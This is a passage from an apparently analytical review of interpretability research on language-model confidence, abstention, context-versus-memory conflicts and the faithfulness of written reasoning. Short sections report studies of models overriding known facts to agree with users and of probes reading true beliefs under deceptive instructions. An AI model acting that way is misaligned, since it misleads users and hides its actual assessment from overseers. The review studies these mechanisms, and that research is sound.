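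Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the strongest steering toward low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. At its strongest, the added vector was only 6% as long as the residual stream it modified.

Steering had a much larger effect on how many answers Gemma withheld than on how well it chose which ones to withhold. When Gemma answered a third of the questions, 59.2% of its answers were correct, compared with 53.7% when it answered 93% of them. Gemma's confidence only modestly predicts whether it is right, so even withholding the answers it was least confident in would not have raised accuracy much. But a general push toward replying "5" to abstain would also produce a small rise.

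To find out how steering worked, Kumaran and colleagues ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through each possible route. They attributed 67.1% of the total effect to redistributed confidence, meaning a shift of calibrated confidence from abstaining to the best answer, and 26.2% to a change in the rule that relates confidence to abstention. The regression also left a direct effect equal to about 39% of the total, so the three add up to roughly 132%. The researchers explain that the parts need not sum to the total in a nonlinear model of this kind.

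### Whether the vector represents confidence

The 67% figure has a more serious problem. Let R be Gemma's confidence in its best answer and F its confidence in "5", with subscript 0 for the unsteered run and 1 for the steered run. The measure of redistributed confidence is:

M = (R₁ − F₁) − (R₀ − F₀)

Under greedy decoding, Gemma abstains exactly when R₁ − F₁ is below zero, or equivalently when the mediator M is below −(R₀ − F₀), where R₀ − F₀ is the question's starting gap. Any intervention that changed Gemma's choice on a given question would therefore have to change M, even if it had nothing to do with confidence.

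Suppose a vector only makes the token "5" more likely. Without steering, Gemma's confidence averaged 0.37 in its best answer and 0.25 in abstaining. If the vector raises confidence in abstaining to 0.40, the other probabilities must shrink to keep the total at 1, and confidence in the best answer falls to about 0.30. Gemma now abstains, and M is about −0.22. This would count as redistributed confidence in the analysis, although the vector did not change Gemma's assessment of the four answers. Kumaran and colleagues also found a correlation of −0.89 between changes in the two confidences, but the same constraint on the total would push that correlation toward −1.

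Their treatment of Phase 4 supports this objection. When they measured GPT-4o's confidence with the option to abstain in the prompt, it correlated with abstention at −0.91, and the threshold added little to the prediction. They concluded that this confidence was "post-decisional", meaning it already reflected the decision, and used Phase 1 confidence as their predictor instead. Yet the mediator in Phase 3 also uses confidence measured with the option to abstain in the prompt.

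The vector is open to a similar doubt. In the group with small gaps, Gemma's confidence averaged 0.29 in its answer and 0.27 in abstaining, so it had come close to replying "5". In the other group the averages were 0.64 and 0.12. A vector from the first group to the second could represent confidence, or a preference for giving any answer over replying "5". Matching the groups makes it unlikely that the vector represents correctness or a preference for a particular option, such as 3. But matching does not remove whatever distinguishes all four options from "5", because averaging over the four keeps what they have in common.

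The best evidence against the view that abstention depends only on a late preference for one token comes from probes of Gemma's activations in Phase 1, when abstaining ("5") was not an option. The probes used activations at the last token before the answer to predict whether Gemma would abstain in Phase 2. The information they added beyond calibrated and verbal confidence predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.77, which fell only to 0.75 after controlling for difficulty, topic and the full spread of probability over the four options. Gemma's activations therefore contained information relevant to abstaining before any prompt offered that choice.

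However, the probes don't show that the steering vector acts on this information. The information predicts abstention even after both confidence measures are taken into account, so it isn't just confidence as either one measures it, and Kumaran and colleagues leave open what it is. Phase 3 is strong evidence that a direction in Gemma's activations controls abstention, but only moderate evidence that this direction represents confidence. A vector built from Phase 1 activations would be a better test because the Phase 1 prompt contains no "5" for the model to prefer.

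### Verbal confidence and commitment

The four-phase study also measured verbal confidence. In a separate run, each model received the question and its own Phase 1 answer, then chose one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings predicted correctness poorly, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for calibrated confidence. But in all four models, each measure improved the prediction of abstention when added to a regression that already included the other. For GPT-4o in Phase 2, the pseudo-R² was 0.153 with calibrated confidence, 0.148 with verbal confidence and 0.215 with both. All three regressions included the control variables.

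Kumaran and colleagues suggest that verbal confidence may reflect a partly separate self-evaluation, which the model makes after choosing an answer. But the regression results alone could also arise without a separate evaluation, just as two inaccurate thermometers together predict the temperature better than either does alone, even though both measure the same temperature.

Their probe results fit both interpretations. At the last token before the answer, Gemma's activations accounted for 58% of the variance in calibrated confidence and 39% in verbal confidence. Given the activations, neither measure helped much in predicting the other. The 58% is not surprising, because the model computes its answer probabilities from the activations at that token. The 39% is more informative, because Gemma gave its verbal rating in a separate run. Activations at the end of the question, before the options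 appeared, predicted neither measure, so the signal seems to arise as the model reads the options.

The lead researcher's second study of verbal confidence, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), tested four models that answered directly and four that reasoned in writing first. Qwen 3 235B was in both groups. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and decided whether to commit, by showing the answer to a user, or abstain.

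Verbal confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating format. Calibrated confidence predicted both about equally well. Kumaran therefore argues that a verbal rating mainly reflects how ready the model is to stand by its answer.

To test whether verbal confidence is just a noisy estimate of correctness, Kumaran removed from it everything that calibrated confidence could linearly predict. If it were just that, Kumaran reasoned, the remainder would be noise and would predict neither abstention nor correctness. In the models that answered directly, the remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but carried almost no information about correctness (0.49).

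That inference holds only if the noise enters when the model reports its confidence. If the model bases its decision on the same noisy estimate, the noise will affect the decision too. Someone who is wrongly sure of an answer will report high confidence and stand by the answer, both because of an ordinary mistaken belief. In some combinations the remainder was lower for correct answers, which Kumaran takes as strong evidence against the noisy-estimate account. But a model that is systematically wrong about which of its answers are right could also show this pattern. The study shows that verbal confidence contains something that predicts commitment but not correctness, which could be either readiness to commit or misplaced confidence.

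Gemma 4 31B provides better evidence about timing. Kumaran recorded its activations immediately after its answer, before any mention of abstaining. A probe predicted the later decision whether to abstain with an AUROC of 0.94 and the answer's correctness with an AUROC of 0.66. At the end of the question, before the options and the answer, the AUROC for the decision was only 0.68. The activations therefore lacked most of the information that predicts the decision until the model had processed the options and the answer.

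Kumaran then built a steering vector from these Phase 1 activations by taking the average over the 100 answers with the highest verbal confidence and subtracting the average over the 100 with the lowest. After removing the part it shared with a similar vector for calibrated confidence, Kumaran added the rest while Gemma 4 was deciding whether to commit. Steering toward low confidence made the model abstain more often, while steering toward high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model abstained only about 15% of the time without steering. Steering with the part of the calibrated-confidence vector that did not overlap with verbal confidence also changed how often the model abstained.

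This largely answers the objection to Phase 3, though in a different model. The model had no option to abstain when Kumaran recorded the activations, so the vector can't simply be a preference for the abstention token. The steering was strong, at 12% of the length of the residual stream, twice the maximum in the Gemma 3 experiment. Kumaran chose the smallest strength that reliably changed behaviour. The result shows that a state related to verbal confidence can cause abstention, but, like the behavioural results, it leaves unclear whether that state is a belief about correctness or a readiness to commit.

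### When models hardly ever abstain

All four models in the first study abstained often enough to analyse, partly because of how Kumaran and colleagues chose models and prompts. They left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of questions in Phase 2. In Phase 4, Gemma 3 27B barely responded to the prompt that worked for GPT-4o. It abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%, and an average of only 34.4% of the time above that. The threshold had no statistically significant effect.

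The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%. For the main experiment, they used the paraphrase that produced 100% abstention. This was reasonable for studying how abstention works when it occurs, but it makes it harder to support their suggestion that different models converge on using confidence in this way, because they dropped or replaced the models and prompts that gave little sign of it.

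Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found this lack of response in a wide range of models. They offered one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining, and a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer, and varied λ up to 100. If the model's chance of being right is c, answering is worth c − λ(1 − c) points on average. It should therefore answer only when c is at least:

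λ/(1 + λ)

The confidence above which answering is worthwhile is 50% for a penalty of 1, 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100. The models still answered nearly everything as the penalty grew, and their verbal confidence hardly changed.

The table gives averages for five of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, with penalties of 10 or more. The scores are rescaled so that results under different penalties can be compared.

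| Model | Verbal confidence | Decisions consistent with it | Actual score | Score if decisions had followed verbal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-Next with reasoning | 94% | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

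Overconfidence is part of the problem. Qwen3-Next's verbal confidence was high enough to justify answering about half the time, and the model would still have lost points if it had followed that confidence. DeepSeek's own ratings, by contrast, usually implied that it should abstain. Wang and colleagues also added an explicit instruction to use the confidence rating when deciding whether to answer, but abstention barely changed.

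Wang and colleagues conclude that models lack the strategic ability to turn uncertainty into decisions. The behaviour supports a narrower claim, that these prompts did not make the models act on their confidence ratings. Because the models almost never abstained, their behaviour doesn't show whether confidence had any effect internally, as with the extreme prompts in the contrast task. Measuring the logit of the abstain response would show whether a larger penalty brings a model closer to abstaining. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that a model's decisions might fit its internal confidence better than its verbal confidence.

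Differences between the tasks could explain much of the disagreement. Kumaran and colleagues stated the threshold in Phase 4, whereas Wang and colleagues left the models to work it out from the penalty. The Phase 2 prompt also falsely warned that some questions had no correct answer. Such warnings can greatly change how often a model abstains. In the later commit-or-abstain study, GPT-4o abstained on 72.2% of the factual questions with a cautious prompt and on 34.6% after Kumaran removed the caution. Rewording the Phase 4 prompt had an even larger effect on Gemma, raising its abstention at the highest threshold from about a third to 100%.

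The format probably matters too. Abstaining by answering "5" is as easy as giving any other option number, whereas declining a difficult exam question goes against a habit of attempting one. The later study made the decision whether to answer a separate question with two possible replies. Its reasoning models still abstained at most 46% of the time on any dataset, even though accuracy was as low as 7% on one of them.

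The prompts can't fully explain the results. Llama 3.1 70B almost never abstained under the same cautious prompt that made DeepSeek abstain on 82% of questions, and the models Wang and colleagues tested hardly responded to a direct instruction to use their confidence. Many models seem to have a confidence signal that can affect abstention, but whether it does appears to depend on the model and on fairly small changes in the prompt. The penalty study and Kumaran's later study both tested Gemini 3 Flash on Humanity's Last Exam, so adding the penalties to Kumaran's separate commit-or-abstain question would be a good way to find out how much the format contributes.

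### A default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In these experiments, the prompt adds the option to abstain. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model that its developer can inspect, declining to answer seems to be the default. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) asked the model which sport Michael Jordan plays, and it answered basketball. When they asked about Michael Batkin, a name it did not recognise, it declined.

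They traced the difference to two groups of features. One group promotes declining to answer and is active by default when a user asks a question. The other responds to familiar names and suppresses the first. When they artificially activated the familiar-name features for Michael Batkin, the model answered that he played chess.

This result is more specific than a steering vector, because it identifies a signal and what that signal switches off. However, the signal tracks familiarity with a name rather than confidence in an answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known one that he did not write. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that his name activated the familiarity signal, which suppressed the default refusal even though the model lacked the specific fact. If other models use similar signals, this would help explain how an internal state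 could predict whether a model answers but give little indication of whether the answer is right. That remains a conjecture, because the evidence comes from a small number of prompts in one model.

### Using confidence to obey

Almost all of these experiments test whether a model uses its confidence to follow an instruction, not whether its confidence can keep it from obeying one. When Gemma abstained more under low-confidence steering, it was still following the prompt, which asks the model to abstain if it is unsure. The default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku does not depend on such a prompt, but it doesn't involve a conflict between the model's answer and an instruction either.

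These studies come closest to a conflict between instruction and confidence at the lowest and highest thresholds in Phase 4. A threshold of 0% is in effect an instruction to answer every question, so the model's confidence should no longer matter. The fitted rule still predicts that GPT-4o will abstain 42% of the time when its confidence is 60% and 9% of the time when it is 95%, so low confidence works against the instruction here. With a threshold of 100%, the rule predicts that GPT-4o will answer anyway 5% of the time at 60% confidence and 30% of the time at 95%, although the second figure may just mean that it sometimes rates itself as completely certain.

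These percentages come from a curve fitted to all 11 thresholds. Such curves can be wrong at the ends, so the actual rates at 0% and 100% would be better evidence. A still better test would drop the threshold and tell the model to reply "5" to every question, or never to reply "5", so that any effect of confidence would work against the instruction.

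## What happens inside when an instruction contradicts what the model knows

The conflict is most direct when the prompt supports one answer and the model's training supports another. Most studies of what happens inside the network in this case use a false statement rather than an order. For example, a prompt might say that the capital of Poland is London and then ask for the capital of Poland. London stands in for the instructed answer B, and Warsaw, which the model learned in training, is its own answer A. Repeating London isn't quite the same as obeying an order to say it, but both require the network to output a word from the prompt instead of the one it would have recalled.

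Researchers have proposed two accounts of how this happens. In the competition account, some components push toward the remembered answer, others push toward the one in the prompt, and the stronger side determines the output. If neither side affects the other, w is 1. In the gating account, the network first selects which source to use and then reduces the other's influence, so w shrinks.

### Heads for memory and heads for the prompt

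Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, paired 248 countries with wrong capitals in almost 63,000 prompts. Their main model, Pythia-1.4b, had no instruction training. It gave the city in the prompt 26% of the time and the capital it had learned in training 43% of the time.

Pythia gave the remembered capital more often when the country was common in the training text, which suggests that w is above zero. It was also more likely to repeat a false city that was rarely mentioned in that text, such as Palikir, than one mentioned often, such as Beijing. The push a therefore varies from question to question even when the prompt's wording stays the same.

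Yu and colleagues then used direct logit attribution to score each of the model's 384 attention heads. They found a "memory head" in layer 15 that consistently favoured the remembered capital and an "in-context head" in layer 19 that favoured the city in the prompt. Multiplying the memory head's output by −0.7 raised the share of answers that repeated the prompt's city from 26% to 86.2% and cut the share that gave the remembered capital to 4%. Strengthening the memory head instead raised the share of remembered capitals only from 43% to 50%.

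With the memory head reversed, the country's frequency in the training text no longer mattered. This does not show that the head carried the model's whole preference for its own answer, because the head was scaled by a factor of −0.7. A factor of 0 would have removed the head, whereas a negative factor makes it push against the answer it used to support. Suppose the head supplies 60% of the preference and other components supply 40%. Reversing the head changes its contribution to −42%, which almost exactly cancels the other 40%. The preference would then seem to have no effect, even though the other components still supported Warsaw.

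The memory head probably supplies facts about places, rather than determining whether the model answers from memory or from the prompt. The words it promotes most strongly are largely geographical, and changing it in the same way on a broader set of facts mostly made the model give neither answer.

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, used 10,000 prompts on more varied subjects. One prompt was "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The remembered answer scored higher than the false one in only 4% of prompts in GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters, and in 30% in Pythia 6.9B.

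Two attention heads accounted for almost 70% of the support for the remembered answer in GPT-2. Both attended to the false answer in the prompt, "Google", and lowered its logit rather than raising the logit of "Apple", the remembered answer. When Ortu and colleagues multiplied these heads' attention to the false word by 5, the share of prompts in which the model favoured the remembered answer rose from 4.13% to 50%. Removing both heads lowered that share to 0.65%. In Pythia, changing three heads also raised the share to 50%.

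In the margin equation, these heads reduce a but don't change d, so a model can give its own answer more often without that answer becoming stronger. Researchers who saw only the outputs might think the model was relying more on its knowledge when it was just copying less.

Ortu and colleagues also found that the remembered answer won more often when the true and false answers were similar in meaning. In Pythia, it won almost 45% of the time in the tenth of prompts where the two answers were most similar. If models resisted the most far-fetched claims, we would expect the reverse. The internal signals for similar words may overlap, so that copying "Google" also raises the logit of "Apple" and narrows the margin. Whatever the cause, this is variation in the push. The study doesn't measure how strongly GPT-2 or Pythia preferred each remembered answer, so it doesn't give a value for w.

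### Heads that change sides

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated these experiments in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* and confirmed the main results in both models. They also found that, without the false sentence, GPT-2 ranked the true answer first on only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. On the other prompts, the "remembered" answer wasn't the one the model would have given, so there was no real conflict to resolve. The main results held after they removed these prompts.

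Their other tests suggest that GPT-2 was hardly responding to an instruction at all. The true answer won between 2% and 6% of the time whether the prompt opened with "Redefine", "Fact Check", "Verify" or "Assess". But when they turned the unfinished sentence into a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), the true answer won 49.8% of the time. GPT-2 had mostly been completing a sentence it had just seen. This kind of compliance doesn't depend on a request, so it would be a mistake to treat these heads as parts for obeying users.

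Ortu and colleagues' change to two heads worked best on questions about products, whose names often contain the answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". In Llama 3.1 8B, comparable changes to the highest-scoring heads raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. Dotsinski and colleagues suggest that the mechanism may be spread over more heads in Llama, or that the scoring method misses the important ones.

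*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) divided attention heads more systematically, labelling the 5% most important for the remembered answer as memory heads and the 5% most important for the prompt's answer as context heads. It located the conflict where the outputs of the two groups merge. This division assumes that a head keeps the same role. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) tested that assumption using false evidence about capital cities, given either as a single sentence or as a coherent, persuasive paragraph. The table lists the four heads in Gemma 2B with the largest effects in the single-sentence case and shows how much removing each one changed the probability of the false answer.

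| Head | After a false sentence | After a false paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

The last two heads resist the false answer in one case and support it in the other. Changes to several heads didn't add up either. After a false paragraph, the probability of the true answer was 0.03. Removing the single most helpful head raised it to 0.12 and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten brought it back down to 0.14. Li and colleagues think that changing earlier heads alters the input to later ones, which then behave differently. (Networks can also compensate for missing parts.)

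To fix this, they ran the model twice. In the first run they recorded the outputs of a few heads that had helped under every kind of evidence, and in the second they added scaled copies of those outputs. This made the models give the remembered answer in most cases, even after a persuasive paragraph. The answer was evidently still recoverable in those cases, although the unmodified models almost never gave it.

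*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites the same results as a reason to doubt that changing any single head will steer a model reliably. These results also make w in the margin equation harder to find. If a head's contribution depends on what else is in the prompt, a researcher can't find w by labelling some heads "memory" and adding up their outputs. The researcher would have to measure each head on the same question with and without the false evidence, to see how much of its original support for A remains.

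Two remembered answers can also conflict when a model's training text contained both. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) traced such conflicts to the last few layers in four models, and tentatively suggests that the model gives the answer whose circuit is most strongly activated. That would be simple competition between the answers. But neither answer comes from the prompt, and the model has no instruction about which to prefer.

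### A switch for the source of the answer

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts containing a false statement ("The capital of France is London"), an instruction either to ignore the context or to listen only to it, and a question. The right response was Paris under the first instruction and London under the second. They counted a question as correct only if the model got both versions right, a measure they call pair accuracy.

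They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 2,048 examples of this task, then looked for the layers that carried the instruction. They ran two prompts that differed only in the instruction and copied the attention outputs at the last token from one run into the other. Copying layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in either direction. Yet London remained unlikely at the last token until after layer 24. The middle layers therefore seem to encode which source to use, and the later layers to produce the answer from that source.

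Minder and colleagues then asked whether a single direction in the residual stream could represent this choice. Let h be the residual stream at the last token after layer 16 and u a vector of length 1. The part of h that lies along u is (h·u)u. They replaced this part with the matching part from the prompt with the opposite instruction, and adjusted u until the swap made the model give the other prompt's answer as often as possible. After that they removed the instruction from the prompt altogether and set the value by hand:

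h′ = h − (h·u)u + c·u

They used c = 6 for the context and c = −6 for memory. If h·u is 4 and c is −6, the residual stream moves by 10 along u and is otherwise unchanged.

Pair accuracy was 83% with the value set by hand, compared with 95% when the trained model was given a written instruction. The same direction worked in the ordinary instruction-trained Llama, which had not been trained on the task. Setting the value by hand there gave 73%, far above that model's accuracy with written instructions. In the base version of Llama, setting the value did not help unless the prompt included worked examples. Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B each had a similar direction of their own. Across versions of Llama, the two instructions were further apart along u in the models that were better at the task (correlation 0.908).

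The direction u is the same for every question, so it can't contain London or Paris. It must work by changing what later layers do, rather than by pushing toward one particular answer. It could do this by raising a or by lowering w, and either change could make the model say London every time.

Minder and colleagues report accuracy, not how the margin varies with the model's preference. The order in which the layers act suggests gating, but they haven't shown that w falls. Plotting the margin against d at several values of c would test this. The line should become flatter under gating, but only move up or down if the switch adds a push.

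It is also unclear how natural the direction is, because the procedure searched for any vector that would flip the answer, in a model that the researchers had trained to switch between sources. The best evidence that it is natural is that it transfers to the ordinary Llama, which had no such training.

Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, computed a direction from the model's activations without a search. They took questions that Qwen2.5-1.5B answered correctly from memory and showed it a false passage about each one. They averaged the activations for the questions where it followed the passage and subtracted the average for those where it kept its own answer. With this direction added, the model followed the passage 56.9% of the time, compared with 46.0% for a random vector of the same length.

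The direction still affected the model's answers after further training. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, raised Qwen's rate of following the context on one test from 58.6% to 96.4%, counting only responses that made a clear choice. Subtracting the original direction from the trained model undid much of the gain on the false passages. The model followed them 42.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% when a random vector was subtracted, though part of this drop came from responses that no longer chose clearly between the two answers. The training seems to have strengthened a mechanism already present in the instruction-trained model.

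Some of their evidence suggests that choosing a source is separate from recalling a fact. Removing the heads that mattered most in the conflict reversed the result on 84.3% of conflict questions, but only 0.8% of matched questions that needed recall alone. If recalled and copied answers simply competed, removing these heads would not obviously affect the two kinds of question so differently.

Gupta and Gupta's direction may partly reflect how well Qwen knew each fact. They built it from the difference between questions on which Qwen kept its own answer and questions on which it did not, and Qwen probably knew the first group better on average. If so, the effect of changing the direction would be evidence that Qwen weighs its knowledge against the passage rather than switching between them. Gupta and Gupta found that adding the direction hardly changed Qwen's answers when there was no passage,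 and they take this as a sign that it affects the choice of source, not the knowledge. But Qwen could favour an answer less strongly and still give it when no passage contradicts it. This objection applies less to the direction that Minder and colleagues found, because they compared the same question under two instructions.

### Recall that is switched off early

The most detailed evidence for gating comes from models that read images as well as text. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, gave such models a false statement in words, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo. The question that followed either named the subject or showed a picture of it. They used only questions that a model had answered correctly without the false statement. Here is how often four of their seven models still gave their own answer:

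| Model and question | Subject named | Subject pictured |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, country of a building | 2.2% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, artist of a work | 4.0% | 52.2% |
| Ministral 3 8B, artist of a work | 25.9% | 74.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B, artist of a work | 13.1% | 6.7% |

Paraselli and colleagues propose an explanation based on how models recall facts. In early and middle layers, the feed-forward parts add information about the subject at the subject's tokens. Attention heads later carry the relevant piece to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. If the network processes the false statement early enough, it may be able to stop the feed-forward parts from adding that information.

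They tested this in three of the smaller models, first by removing the feed-forward parts at the subject's tokens, five layers at a time. This moved the margin strongly toward the false answer for pictured subjects but changed it little for named subjects, which suggests that those layers were already contributing little when the subject was named.

Next they stopped the subject's tokens from attending to the false statement. For named subjects, the margin shifted toward the model's own answer. When they repeated this but restored the feed-forward outputs from the normal run, most of the shift disappeared. So attending to "Tokyo" had been suppressing recall of Paris or France at an early stage. With pictures, blocking the attention had only a small effect.

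The network needs many layers to work out what a picture shows, and by then the input has already passed through the layers that recall facts. In the last test, Paraselli and colleagues took the picture's representation from a late layer and inserted it at the first layer, so that the network could identify the subject from the start. The models then gave their own answer much less often, close to the rate for named subjects.

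For a named subject, then, the model's own answer is weak because the network recalls less of it, leaving little to weigh against the prompt. This matches the case in which the fact never reaches the output and w is close to 0. But the experiments do not measure w. Paraselli and colleagues didn't divide the questions by how strongly the models preferred their own answers, and Ministral kept its answer often enough, even for named subjects, that some preferences may well have reached the output.

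Earlier research found that models recall facts less reliably from pictures than from names. If confidence determined compliance, models should follow the contradicting instruction more often when given a picture instead of a name, but most followed it less often. Compliance seems to depend on whether the network identifies the subject in time to suppress the fact. This timing can produce a large difference in compliance without any deliberation.

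The mechanism is not universal, since Gemma 3 27B treated names and pictures much alike. Size alone doesn't explain this exception, because the largest Qwen model still showed a gap between names and pictures on some questions. The suppression also depends on a close match between the subject and the statement. Models gave their own answer less often when the false statement referred to the same picture as the question than when the statement was written, but this effect was weaker when the statement and the question used different pictures of the same subject.

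### Whether the switch is obedience or a policy

The switch in Llama carries out the user's instruction in both of its settings. The model answers London when told to rely only on the context, and Paris when told to ignore it. In the second case it uses its own knowledge because the user said to, so the two settings are not "obey" and "resist".

The behaviour of larger models is consistent with this account. In Jeripity Venkata's tests, a fact's familiarity mattered when models were told to use their own knowledge, but not when they were told to use only the document. A switch that blocks memory completely but the document only partly would produce this result, as would a very large push under the document-only instruction.

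Whether the model has a policy for setting the switch depends on what sets it when the prompt doesn't say which source to use. A sensible model might trust a recent official document on a point it knows little about, but trust its own knowledge over an anonymous post that contradicts basic geography. If the value along u changed in this way, the model would be choosing between sources for something like a reason, even if its confidence in the particular answer had no effect once it had chosen a source. Raz's patient similarly decides whether to trust the doctor, then lets the doctor choose the pill.

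A policy of this kind would be easy to misread from the margin. Suppose confidence helps set the switch, which then shuts out one source entirely. Below some level of d, the model would follow the prompt with a nearly constant margin, and above that level it would give its own answer. Confidence would determine the outcome, but an estimate of w based only on questions below that level would be zero.

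The order of computation in Llama's layers is compatible with such a policy but doesn't show that it exists. The switch has its value by about layer 16, before either answer is prominent at the last token, so it can't depend on comparing the finished answers there. But information about the subject is available earlier at the subject's own tokens, and an attention head could carry a signal of familiarity from there in time to affect the switch. Minder and colleagues suggest future work on models that decide for themselves when to rely on the context. In their own experiments they set the switch by instruction or by hand, which gives good evidence that models can carry out a choice of source but no evidence that models make that choice themselves.

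### Whether the own answer survives

When a model follows an instruction to say that the capital of Poland is London, the correct answer, Warsaw, may still be represented somewhere in the network. The model's confidence in Warsaw can change its output only if later components don't cancel that answer before the end of the computation.

In GPT-2, Ortu and colleagues found that the logits of the true and the false answer both rose through the layers, from below 1 to around 15 at the end. For example, when a prompt contains the false claim that Google makes the iPhone, the logit for Apple keeps rising even though Google's ends up higher. By itself, this rise is weak evidence that the network still recalls the fact. If the late layers raise the logits of all technology companies because the sentence calls for one, Apple's would rise even without that recall. Comparing Apple with a company that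 neither the fact nor the prompt mentions, such as Samsung, would show how much of the rise is specific to Apple.

An earlier study found correct answers in the middle layers that later layers overrode. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models prompts containing several worked examples with wrong labels, and used the logit lens to read a prediction at each layer. In early layers, the predictions were about as accurate as after correctly labelled examples, but from a certain layer onward, accuracy fell after the wrongly labelled ones. Some heads in late layers attended to and copied the wrong labels, and removing these heads reduced the loss of accuracy.

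That last result suggests that the right answer was still available near the end and competing with the wrong one, because the model gave the right answer more often once the heads were removed. But the same heads might both copy the wrong label and cancel the right answer. In that case, removing them would restore accuracy even if the right answer had had no effect on the original output. Predictions at each layer show which answer is ahead, but the researchers would also need to know whether the wrong answer's final lead was smaller on questions where the right answer had been further ahead in earlier layers.

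Agreement with a user's mistaken opinion seems to follow a similar course. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used the logit lens and activation patching and found that the preference for the user's answer emerged in late layers, which they describe as an override of knowledge the model has learned. They also found that the user's claimed expertise made little difference to the models' behaviour, and that the models did not appear to encode it. This is evidence against the idea that the models they tested had a policy of deferring to people who know more.

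In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to judge whether statements were true, under neutral, truthful and deceptive instructions. The deceptive instructions changed the models' representations most in early to middle layers, not late ones. Probes could still predict whether each model would output "true" or "false".

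These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies measured different things. A change in early layers may show only that the network has registered an instruction to lie, not that it has already lost the true answer. The logit lens measures a preference between answers, which can appear much later. But Paraselli and colleagues found that a false statement can weaken recall in early layers, so a late override can't be the full explanation. The true answer probably stays readable through more layers in some kinds of conflict than in others, and no single range of layers holds it in all of them.

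Probes are also easy to misinterpret in experiments on lying. If a model always lies as instructed, it outputs "false" for every true statement and "true" for every false one, so a probe can identify the true statements by detecting the planned output and reversing it. A better test is to train the probe while the model answers honestly and apply it unchanged when the model lies. If the probe still labels the true statements as true, it is probably not just detecting the planned output.

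Even a successful test would not show that the model's preference for the true answer was counteracting the false one. A model has to compute the true answer before it can give the opposite, so the true answer persists because the task requires it, much as a model needs its confidence to follow an instruction to abstain when unsure. The effect on the margin may even be the opposite of what weighing would produce. If the model reverses its preference, preferences of 3, 5 and 7 for the true answer become margins of 3, 5 and 7 for the false one. The margin for the false answer then grows with the original preference for the true one, and w is −1.

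An order to give a particular wrong answer avoids this problem, because a model can say London without knowing anything about Warsaw. If Warsaw stays readable under that order, the network has recalled it without needing to, and the margins can show whether it still affects the answer. A judgement can also be separate from the behaviour it might be expected to control in other settings. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that models encode whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it.

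## Whether written reasoning makes the decision

Developers now train many models to write out reasoning before answering. If a user tells such a model to say that the capital of Poland is London, it might first write that the capital is really Warsaw, that the user may be running a test, and that it will do as asked. This looks like deliberation, and writing does let the network do something it otherwise couldn't. While the network computes one token, the results of a late layer can't reach an earlier one. Once the model has written "Warsaw", the word is part of the input, and every layer can use it when computing later tokens. A model that writes first can therefore compare its finished answer with the instruction, whereas the switch in Llama takes its value before either answer is prominent.

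A model's written reasoning may not cause its decision. The prompt may lead to the reasoning, and the reasoning to the answer. Or the network may compute an answer while it processes the prompt, and that answer may then shape both the reasoning and the output. In both cases, the reader sees arguments followed by a matching conclusion. In the marshmallow game, explanations from the models that obeyed nearly always cited the instruction, which is compatible with either case.

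### Decisions that a probe can read in advance

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested whether reasoning models have chosen an action before they write anything. The models could call an external tool, such as a weather service, or they could answer directly, ask for missing details or decline. The study used two open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two benchmarks. Just before the first word of reasoning, a linear probe predicted whether the model would end up calling a tool, with an AUROC above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and benchmark and above 0.95 in three.

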